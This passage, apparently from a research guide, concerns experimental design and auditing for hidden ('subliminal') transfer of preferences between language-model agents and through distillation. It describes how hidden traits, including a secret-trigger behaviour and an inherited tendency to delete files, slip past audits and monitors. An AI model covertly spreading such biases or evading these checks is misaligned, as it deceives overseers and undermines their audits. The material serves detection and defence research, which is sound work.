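| Nothing, because Llama drops the number | At the placebo rate | No | At the placebo rate |

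If the number itself carries the preference, the Llama model can pass it on without being affected, and the last agent associates it with lions again. If each agent instead has to acquire the preference and express it through its wording, transfer stops at Llama, because Llama never acquires the preference. Both explanations predict that the middle agent will show no preference for lions, but only the first predicts that the last agent will show one.

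A second chain made only of Qwen models would show how large an effect to expect at the last agent. If the effect is smaller with Llama in the middle, Llama might be writing about the number less warmly, or a middle Qwen's own preference for lions might be strengthening the effect in the all-Qwen chain. To test the second explanation, experimenters could have a middle Qwen write about a placebo number, then replace that number with 613 before the last agent reads the message. If the edited message has as large an effect as an unedited one, the middle agent's preference added nothing.

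The weakest assumption is that 613 has no effect on Llama. Training experiments suggest that such links can carry over slightly between model families. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama student on the same million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named it in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also finds that transfer does not require teacher and student to share initial weights, training data or architecture, and that it can be stronger in one direction than in the other.

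Experimenters should measure Llama's response to 613 precisely enough to rule out all but a very small effect. They should also run the reverse chain, Llama to Qwen to Llama, using a number that makes only Llama favour the lion. If the last agent shifts in both chains and the middle agent shifts in neither, a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain the result.

### Sampled answers and log-probabilities

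Reading an answer's probability directly from the model removes the randomness of sampling. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), this cuts the variance of the average score by two thirds compared with sampling one answer per question. It works only if the model answers in its first token, without reasoning beforehand.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute, and Miller advises against it. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its most probable answer. A rise in the probability of "lion" from 1% to 2% would then go undetected, while a rise from 49% to 51% could make the model switch from never answering "lion" to always answering it.

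To read the probability of an animal's name, experimenters usually write the start of the answer themselves, such as "My favourite animal is the". This can distort the rate. Suppose a model opens its answer in this way only 5% of the time, and then says "lion" in 20% of cases. Otherwise it explains that it is an AI without favourites, and mentions lions in 1% of those answers. The true rate is

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 2%

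but the fixed opening gives 20%. Now suppose a conversation about a beloved number makes the model use the direct opening 20% of the time. The true rate rises to 4.8%, although the model is no fonder of lions than before, and the reading with the fixed opening doesn't change at all. A compromise is to let the model write its own openings, read the probability of "lion" at the point where an animal's name would come, and average the results. Experimenters should also report how often the model declines to choose.

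Gisler and colleagues counted any sampled answer that contained the animal's name as a string of letters. This is safe for "dolphin", but for "lion" it would also count "sea lion", "stallion" and, after a conversation about numbers, "million".

### Numbers split into digits

Some questions require the probability of the number itself, for example whether an agent that loves lions becomes more likely to write 613. Qwen models split the number into digits, so its log-probability is a sum:

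log P(613) = log P(6) + log P(1 | 6) + log P(3 | 61)

This is the probability that the text begins with "613", so it also includes 6130. The problem is worse for short numbers, since the score for "6" includes every number that begins with 6.

Longer numbers also have more terms in the sum, which tends to lower their scores. Dividing by the number of digits is meant to correct for this, but Velmurugan found that it can produce an association where none exists. The table gives the average correlation, in two small Qwen3 models, between how strongly an animal preference favours each number and how strongly the number favours the animal.

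| Numbers and scoring | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Three digits only, sum | −0.050 | −0.048 |
| One to three digits, sum | −0.098 | −0.162 |
| One to three digits, average per digit | +0.097 | +0.233 |
| The same average, standardised within each length | −0.049 | −0.032 |

The positive values in the third row come from differences between numbers of different lengths. Among numbers of the same length, there is no positive relationship. Averaging changes how one-, two- and three-digit numbers rank as groups, and the groups that score higher also happen to favour the animals more. Similarly, shoe size is related to reading ability among children of mixed ages because older children have bigger feet and read better. The simplest remedy is to compare three-digit numbers only with other three-digit numbers.

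### Hints that a keyword filter misses

A filter for the word "lion" would miss a message that calls 613 the golden king of numbers. Models pick up such hints easily. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) reports that when GPT-4o was told that a man likes yellow and asked to complete a sentence about his job, it said he was a school bus driver. The forum post *subliminal learning across models* describes text that still had associations with subjects such as New York City or Catholicism after being aggressively filtered for both explicit and implicit mentions of them.

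To check their paraphrases further, Gisler and colleagues had a second judge model rescore a sample of those on neutral subjects. It rejected about 2% of the paraphrases that the first judge had accepted. They also looked for words that dolphin-loving teachers used more than neutral ones. The dolphin-loving teachers used "wave" five times and the neutral ones used it once, but in harmless contexts such as sound waves.

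For a network, a guessing test would be more direct. Experimenters remove the numbers from the messages, mix messages from the linked and placebo arms, and ask people or other models to judge which animal each sender might favour. If the judges guess better than chance, the remaining text contains hints. Removing the numbers is essential when the judge is a model, because a judge built on Qwen might answer "lion" through the same hidden link under study.

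### Discarded conversations

Throwing out every conversation that mentions lions can also bias the comparison between arms. The mentions occur after the seeding, and 613 may make them more likely. The filter could then remove more conversations from the linked arm than from the placebo arm, including those where the effect was strongest.

Discarding even a small share of conversations can greatly change the measured rate. Weckbecker and colleagues discarded under 1%, but Agent 5 answered "lion" at most about 0.2% of the time. If they had dropped half a percent of conversations, and Agent 5 would have answered "lion" in all of them, including them would have more than tripled the rate. Replacing messages that mention lions with new ones doesn't solve this, since it also keeps only text that passed the filter.

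Experimenters should report how many conversations they discarded in each arm and give the result with and without them. They can also calculate upper and lower limits on the effect. For the upper limit, they assume that every discarded conversation in the linked arm led to "lion" and none in the placebo arm did. For the lower limit, they assume the reverse. These limits are too wide to be comfortable if the model rarely names the animal, which is another reason to choose one it names more often.

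### How many conversations the experiment needs

Suppose the placebo rate is 1% and experimenters want to detect a rise to 2%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula for the number of independent answers in each arm:

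m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

Two hundred answers from one agent after one conversation aren't independent, because they all follow the same messages. If the correlation between them is 0.05, the required number grows by what statisticians call the design effect:

1 + (200 − 1) × 0.05 = 10.95

Each arm then needs about 25,000 answers, or 127 conversations with 200 answers each. An analysis that ignored the correlation would report a standard error 3.3 times too small. Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one in a reading test where many questions share a passage.

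Asking more questions after each conversation soon stops helping, as the same formula shows:

| Answers per conversation | Conversations per arm | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,300 | about 2,300 |
| 20 | 226 | 4,520 |
| 50 | 160 | 8,000 |
| 200 | 127 | 25,400 |
| 1,000 | 118 | 118,000 |

Increasing the number of answers from 200 to 1,000 reduces the number of conversations needed by only nine. The best choice depends on how much compute a conversation takes compared with an answer, and in a long chain the conversation probably takes more.

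The correlation of 0.05 is a guess that a pilot study would have to replace. For very rare outcomes, Rutterford and colleagues recommend instead measuring how much the rate varies between conversations, relative to its average. Their formula gives 52 conversations if the standard deviation equals the average, and about 140 if it is 1.8 times the average, which is roughly what a correlation of 0.05 implies here.

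### Numbers, question wordings and repeated tests

Conversations about the same number also resemble each other. Suppose answers from different conversations about one number have a correlation of just 0.01. With 20 conversations per number and 200 answers per conversation, the design effect becomes

1 + 199 × 0.05 + 200 × 19 × 0.01 ≈ 49

and each arm needs 29 numbers, or 580 conversations. With five conversations per number, it needs 44 numbers but only 220 conversations. More numbers are therefore worth more than more conversations about the same ones. Weckbecker and colleagues handled this correctly in their significance tests, which used one rate per number, but they had only ten numbers in each group. If a target has only a handful of strongly linked numbers, experimenters can still study those, but their conclusions won't extend to linked numbers in general.

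The wording of the question also adds uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that when a model judges text, standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and the phrasing of the prompt were 53% to 70% too small. Collecting more data made the problem worse, because the reported intervals shrank around a value that still depended on those choices. An experiment on hidden transfer should therefore use many wordings, the same ones in every arm, and compare the arms within each wording. If two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference.

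Ten animals and five receiving agents make 50 tests, so at the 5% level we would expect two or three false alarms even if nothing spread. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and holding each to a stricter threshold. The smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 50, the next below 0.05 ÷ 49 and so on. Once one fails, it and all the larger ones count as not significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this correction and a sample-size calculator.

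Testing the hops in order loses less statistical power. The experimenters pool the animals and test Agent 1 first, then test each later agent only if the previous result was significant. Each test can use the full 5% level, because a false alarm can occur only if the test is wrong about the first agent that the bias didn't reach. The experimenters should commit to the order and the analysis beforehand, as Vaid did in a written protocol for each experiment. Vaid also had model readers check the flagged code without being told which condition it came from.

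A non-significant result should be reported with the size of the effect the experiment could have missed. If the estimated effect at the fifth hop is 0.2 percentage points with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, the lion's rate could still have almost doubled, from 1% to 1.9%.

### Contagion and common causes

Agents can give the same answer without having influenced each other, because they run on the same weights or have read the same document. Social scientists have long had this difficulty with people. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski found that data on a group generally can't reveal how far its members follow the group's average behaviour. He called this the reflection problem, because an observer who sees a person and their mirror image move together may not be able to tell which one causes the movement.

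*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two main sources of confusion: people who are already similar tend to become friends (homophily), and friends tend to share an environment. In its example, two students become friends because both were recently injured, and their injuries also make them gain weight. Someone who didn't know about the injuries might conclude that weight gain is contagious.

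Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that observation alone can't separate contagion from homophily based on an unrecorded trait without strong assumptions. Knowing who changed first doesn't solve the problem, because in their simulated network one person's past behaviour predicted what a friend did later even though nobody influenced anybody. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that agents in the same community on a social platform for language models wrote more similar posts than agents paired at random. Those agents may have become more alike by interacting, or they may have been alike from the start.

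Unlike observers, experimenters who build their own networks can decide who writes to whom and randomly assign each network the linked number or the placebo. Shared weights then raise the rate of "lion" equally in both arms, so their effect cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The assignment must apply to whole networks because all the agents in a network are exposed to the same seed.

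If agents share files, the experiment needs a further control, because an agent can write to a common folder as well as send messages. In this control, the experimenters seed an agent with 613 but intercept its messages and replace them with messages from a placebo network. If the other agents still name the lion more often, the bias reached them by another path.

### Changes that agents don't mention

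*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) shows why experimenters have to question every agent instead of relying on the messages. The study simulated 4,400 networks of 18 to 42 agents, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. In each network, either one agent argued for a policy or two agents argued opposite sides, over ten rounds. After each round, the other agents rated their agreement on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged the seven possible ratings, weighting each by the probability that the model would choose it. This average can register a small shift even when the most likely rating stays the same.

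With a single persuader, 53% of the GPT-4o agents moved noticeably towards its position and ended on its side. Yet across the study, only 0.18% of messages from the agents being persuaded openly reversed a position, and about 12% softened one. Because this influence was overt, a reader could see the persuader's arguments. With a hidden bias, neither the sender's messages nor the recipient's would reveal the change.

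The researchers also logged every message each agent saw and related these messages to the next change in its stance. With two rival persuaders, each direct message was associated with a shift of 0.0025 to 0.0069 towards its sender on a scale from 0 to 1. With one persuader, the estimates were close to zero and differed in direction between models, although many agents had changed their minds. A log of exposures therefore isn't enough to explain a change. The researchers describe the results as associations, partly because an agent's starting opinion depended on its place in the network. Every network in the main experiment also had a persuader, so there is no measure of how far opinions would have drifted without one.

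Repeated questioning can contaminate an experiment on hidden transfer. If an agent answers "lion" in the middle of a conversation, the word stays in its context and may appear in its next message. Experimenters can avoid this by questioning a copy of the agent and then deleting the copy.

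## Finding hidden transfer in a running system

An operator who suspects a hidden bias in a working network usually has its logs and models, but no control network whose agents did the same work while discussing a placebo number. The operator therefore has to work back from odd answers to a cause that isn't stated in any message.

It helps to check first whether each agent's weights still match the original file. If they match, the bias must come from something the agent reads, such as its conversation, its instructions or a memory file. If someone has since trained the agent, the bias may be in its weights.

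### What the messages show

Repeated orders to praise 613 are easy to notice in a log. A program could find less obvious fixations by counting how often each agent mentions each number, name or phrase and comparing the counts with those from other networks that do similar work. The program would also flag invoice numbers, prices and port numbers, which agents repeat for good reasons. A number is more suspicious if it has no purpose in the task, or if agents praise it and ask others to do the same.

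The operator couldn't tell from the log what a suspicious number does, but could find out with an experiment on one model. The operator tells a fresh copy to love 613, asks it a wide range of questions, and compares its answers with those of copies told to love other numbers. This is far less work than testing every possible pairing of a number and an animal.

Reading an agent's output is much less useful for finding hidden transfer when another agent has trained on it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither human annotators nor frontier models could reliably spot the risk in such data. It proposes a test to run before the model trains on the data, which adds the data's average internal representation to the model's hidden states and checks how its answers change. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) point out in *Subliminal Steering* that the tester still has to know which topics to ask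 about.

### Regular probing

An operator can ask a temporary copy of each agent the same questions every day and record how the answers change. The copy should keep the agent's system prompt and conversation, since a bias may not show without them.

With 100 agents, 50 questions and a 1% false-alarm rate for each comparison, the operator would get about 50 false alarms a day from a network with no bias. One remedy is to base the alarm threshold on the largest change that normally occurs across the whole set of questions. Madl used a similar method in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* to search a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens for one that had become unusually probable. Madl recorded the largest change in each of 30 models with no hidden trait, and set the threshold so that only 5% of such models should exceed it. The actual false-alarm rate was 6.7%.

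This threshold accounts for chance, but a shift that exceeds it can still have an ordinary cause. For example, an agent that has been booking safaris may well name the lion more often. In the six-agent experiment, even conversations about random numbers changed the agents' answers.

Agents that are still training are harder to probe. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of animal names in five small models throughout training. Some preferences rose sharply and then fell, so a test at the end would have missed them. The probabilities also moved when the teacher had no preference, and the size of the change was strongly related to how likely the model was to name the animal before training. A single test can therefore miss a real change or pick up a harmless one.

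### Testing more than the expected preference

A probe can also fail because it tests for the wrong preference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong trained students on the outputs of teachers with a favourite colour, animal or city, and measured how much the probability of each of the 30 options in the category changed. In 678 of 900 cases (75%), another option gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

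The teacher's favourite gained most in 25% of cases, compared with the 3% expected by chance among 30 options. It is therefore the best single guess, but another option usually gains more.

Testing only for the teacher's own preference can miss large changes in the student. A student of a teacher that preferred vermilion was only about 17% more likely than a control student to name vermilion. Its typical probability of naming scarlet rose about 500-fold, and its probability of naming red rose more than 50,000-fold, from a very low starting point. An operator who tested only for vermilion would probably have found nothing.

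Recording every answer in the category solves this problem, but it also picks up changes that show training has affected the model and reveal little about what the teacher preferred. Early in training, for example, the students of 29 of the 30 colour teachers became less likely to name blue, the original model's usual answer, and more likely to name most other colours. These results come from training, and nobody has checked whether a number in a conversation also makes a target's close relatives more likely answers.

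### Comparison with a fresh copy, and replay

An agent is easy to compare with a fresh copy of the model that has no conversation, but almost any conversation will make the agent's answers differ from the copy's. A fairer comparison would give the fresh copy a log of similar length from another network that does the same job, or from the same network before the suspicious number appeared. Using several such logs would show how much answers normally vary.

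If someone has trained the agent further, the operator can also compare its hidden states with the original model's. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), this can expose a preference that a student model picked up from number lists. The operator can check which words the difference makes more likely, or add the difference to a model and observe its behaviour. Ordinary training also changes hidden states, so this comparison too needs a control model trained on similar data from an unbiased source.

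To help find the messages responsible for a change, the operator can replay the logged conversation to a fresh copy of the agent with one message removed and check whether the answers return to normal. If ten messages mention 613, removing one may make no difference because the other nine remain, so it is also worth testing each message in a conversation that contains nothing else.

Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 answers per version, so testing 200 messages this way would take 460,000 answers. Reading log-probabilities, where the model allows it, takes much less computation. At the 5% level, the 200 tests would also produce about ten false alarms. Correlation between answers from the same conversation greatly increased the sample size needed for the controlled experiment, but it matters less here because the operator only wants to know about these particular messages.

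Replay reveals influence of any kind, including the obvious influence of a message about a zoo. To find out whether the number is responsible, the operator can replay the message with a different number, as in a controlled experiment. The replay has to use the same model version as the original run, which may be impossible if the provider has since replaced it.

### Inferring a preference from training data

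Researchers have built several methods to infer a teacher's preference from its apparently unrelated outputs, but they designed them for training sets with thousands of examples. A one-way chain of six agents produces only five messages between agents, so the success rates below are weak evidence of how well these methods would work on short conversations.

Zur and colleagues tried to identify each teacher's animal from token frequencies. For each animal, they compared how often the numbers they considered entangled with it appeared in each teacher's lists. This identified the right animal for most datasets but failed for some, including elephants. The animals it missed tended to be ones that students also had trouble picking up. The method needs a list of candidate animals, as well as datasets from other teachers for comparison.

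Entangled numbers may also be a poor guide to what a student learns. Zhao and Zhong tested several ways of predicting which preferences a student would gain from two-digit number lists. A measure based on the entangled numbers barely correlated with the actual gains (−0.13 to 0.06 across four categories). A measure that compared how two teachers' preferences changed the probabilities of all the numbers did better (0.28 to 0.63).

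Hu and colleagues had more success with a method called SALVE, which searches for the system prompt that best explains the data:

1. Keep the model's weights fixed and put 128 adjustable vectors where its system prompt would normally go. Adjust them until the model finds the data as probable as possible.
2. Ask the model to write out its system prompt, which turns the vectors into ordinary sentences.
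3. Build the prompt one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict a sample of the data.

Tests of SALVE used sets of 10,000 number lists from teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The prompt it recovered named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method of the same kind did so in 17, and seven other prompt-search methods never did. SALVE also worked on lists that had hardly changed the student trained on them. A warning from SALVE therefore means that the data contain a preference, which an agent trained on them may not have acquired.

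The recovered prompts can include invented details. For example, one correctly described flattery but also included a complaint about carbohydrates. Hu and colleagues studied only datasets they knew contained a hidden effect, plus random controls. If a dataset contains several hidden effects, a single prompt may capture only the strongest.

SALVE would probably recover a love of 613 from the six-agent chain, because the seeded agent's system prompt contained that preference. An operator can already see the number in the messages, and the recovered prompt would probably not mention lions.

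Morgulis and Hewitt recover a direction in the model's hidden states instead of a prompt. They biased teachers by adding a steering vector while the teachers wrote number lists, then trained a new vector to explain the lists. Across four models, the new vector pointed in much the same direction as the original. When they added it to a model answering neutral questions, GPT-4o could identify the bias from the answers, though less well for whole phrases than for animals. In preliminary tests, the method failed when a system prompt had biased the teacher, so an operator who didn't know the source of the bias couldn't rely on this method.

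If one teacher has produced several kinds of training data, an operator can look for what they have in common. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, train a copy of the same model on each dataset and record how its weights change. They assume that a hidden trait changes the weights in nearly the same way each time, while the effect on useful skills varies. Their method, STIFLE, estimates the direction of the trait as

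û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how the changes vary between datasets. If the two directions vary independently, this amounts to dividing the average change along each by its variance. Suppose the change for a coding skill averages 10 with a variance of 25, and the change for a hidden trait averages 1 with a variance of 0.01. The results are 0.4 for the skill and 100 for the trait, although the skill's average change was ten times larger.

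Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B this way without specifying in advance what to look for. Exaggerating the change along the recovered direction made the model mention the animal in unrelated conversations. They describe the method as a screening tool because it always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait. It might also pick up a harmless habit that appears in all the teacher's work, such as a way of formatting answers.

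### Why the right audit depends on where the signal is

Madl explains why a test that works well for one hidden trait can fail completely for another. Some traits make a particular word more likely and depend on the model's output vectors, and a scan of the finished model finds these easily. The scan compares students' word probabilities on neutral prompts with those of students that had no hidden trait. In two model families, it scored 0.999 and 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The hidden word was among the five most suspicious for all 32 students tested in each family.

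Other traits depend on computation in the model's earlier layers and don't correspond to any one word. Madl trained students to imitate a teacher that agreed with users' false claims, but excluded words such as "yes" and "wrong" from the training signal. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency. The scan detected that something had changed, but suppressing the words it flagged left the behaviour intact. The tests also missed a behaviour that appeared only after a secret trigger, even though one of them was an active attempt to bring it out without the trigger.

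Testing before training has the same limitation. Madl checked whether a student's first training step would move its weights in the same direction as the teacher's had moved. In a small image classifier, the check predicted transfer almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95. For single-word preferences in a Qwen model, it did no better than chance. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of safe cases, it missed 70% of the cases where the preference transferred.

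Most of Madl's students learned from the teacher's full word probabilities, which reveal more than the text agents normally exchange. The scan might do worse on students trained on ordinary messages. The kind of bias still matters when choosing probes, because a liking for lions can make a particular word more probable, whereas a loss of truthfulness may not. To measure lost truthfulness, Madl subtracted the change in agreement with true claims from the change in agreement with false ones, so that a model that had only become more agreeable would not count as biased.

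### Defensive measures

No one has tested a measure designed to stop a subliminal bias in a network. The six-agent experiment didn't test any defences, so most of the evidence about them comes from studies of training or overt influence.

| Measure | Evidence from training | Evidence from networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing model families | Often weakens transfer, with exceptions | Not tested with a hidden bias |
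| Rewording messages | Mixed | Agents' own rewording didn't stop the spread; no test with a separate rewriter |
| Clearing context | Doesn't remove a bias from the weights | Tested only with overt influence |
| Limiting who trains on whose output | Closes this route, but not transfer through messages | Not tested |
| Penalising early changes during training | Large reduction in small models | Not tested |
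| Naming the trait in the training prompt | Worked for owls | Not tested |

Mixing model families may limit hidden transfer, but it doesn't reliably block every kind of preference. Weckbecker and colleagues expect the link between a number and an animal to differ between models, which is why mixing might help. However, Madl found that a preference for a single word passed at full strength from a Pythia model to RedPajama-3B, which its developers had trained independently. The two models split text into tokens in the same way, which may have helped the transfer.

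Evidence conflicts on whether paraphrasing prevents transfer. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues report in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that paraphrasing the prompts in the training data mostly suppressed it. Yanagisawa and colleagues paraphrased solutions to maths problems, and student models still picked up the preference in many settings. In a conversation about 613, a faithful paraphrase would keep the number. It might work better to pass on only what the next agent needs, such as a file name or a test result, and leave out any praise of numbers. This wouldn't remove a number that was part of the result.

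An operator should reset all the agents together and check their memory files, because if only one agent's context is cleared, the others can pass the number back to it. In the coding teams that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, overt ideas spread mainly through the agents' contexts, and further messages could reinforce them. A warning like the one that stopped mind viruses might also keep agents from passing on the number.

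Restricting training is more important if agents can take harmful actions. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, a teacher agent had a strong tendency to delete files, and a student trained on records of its actions acquired the same tendency. An operator who kept track of which agents trained on whose output would at least know where to look. Madl also recommends controlling the teacher and its data, since tests of the finished model missed the more complex behaviours. If training on agents' logs is unavoidable, using logs from several teachers may help. Schrodi and colleagues found that using several teachers mostly suppressed transfer, although it would presumably help less if the teachers shared the bias.

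Developers can also use liminal training, proposed by Yanagisawa and colleagues, which penalises a student for moving away from the original model's word probabilities. The penalty stays at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. When students trained on number lists, it cut the average rise in the probability of the teacher's animal from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. With maths solutions, the rise fell from 3.3 points to 0.85, while the students' maths scores improved almost as much as without the penalty (22.2 points against 23.0). Results differed between models. Gemma3-4B's preference for the animal still rose by 4.1 points, and Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points of its improvement in maths.

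Liminal training works even if the developer doesn't know what the hidden trait is, whereas inoculation prompting requires the developer to mention the trait in the system prompt during training and remove the prompt afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that in preliminary tests with GPT-4.1, every prompt that directly mentioned owls stopped the student from developing a general preference for them. An operator who suspected a preference for owls could use such a prompt when retraining an agent, but the method would offer little protection against a preference nobody had thought to test for.
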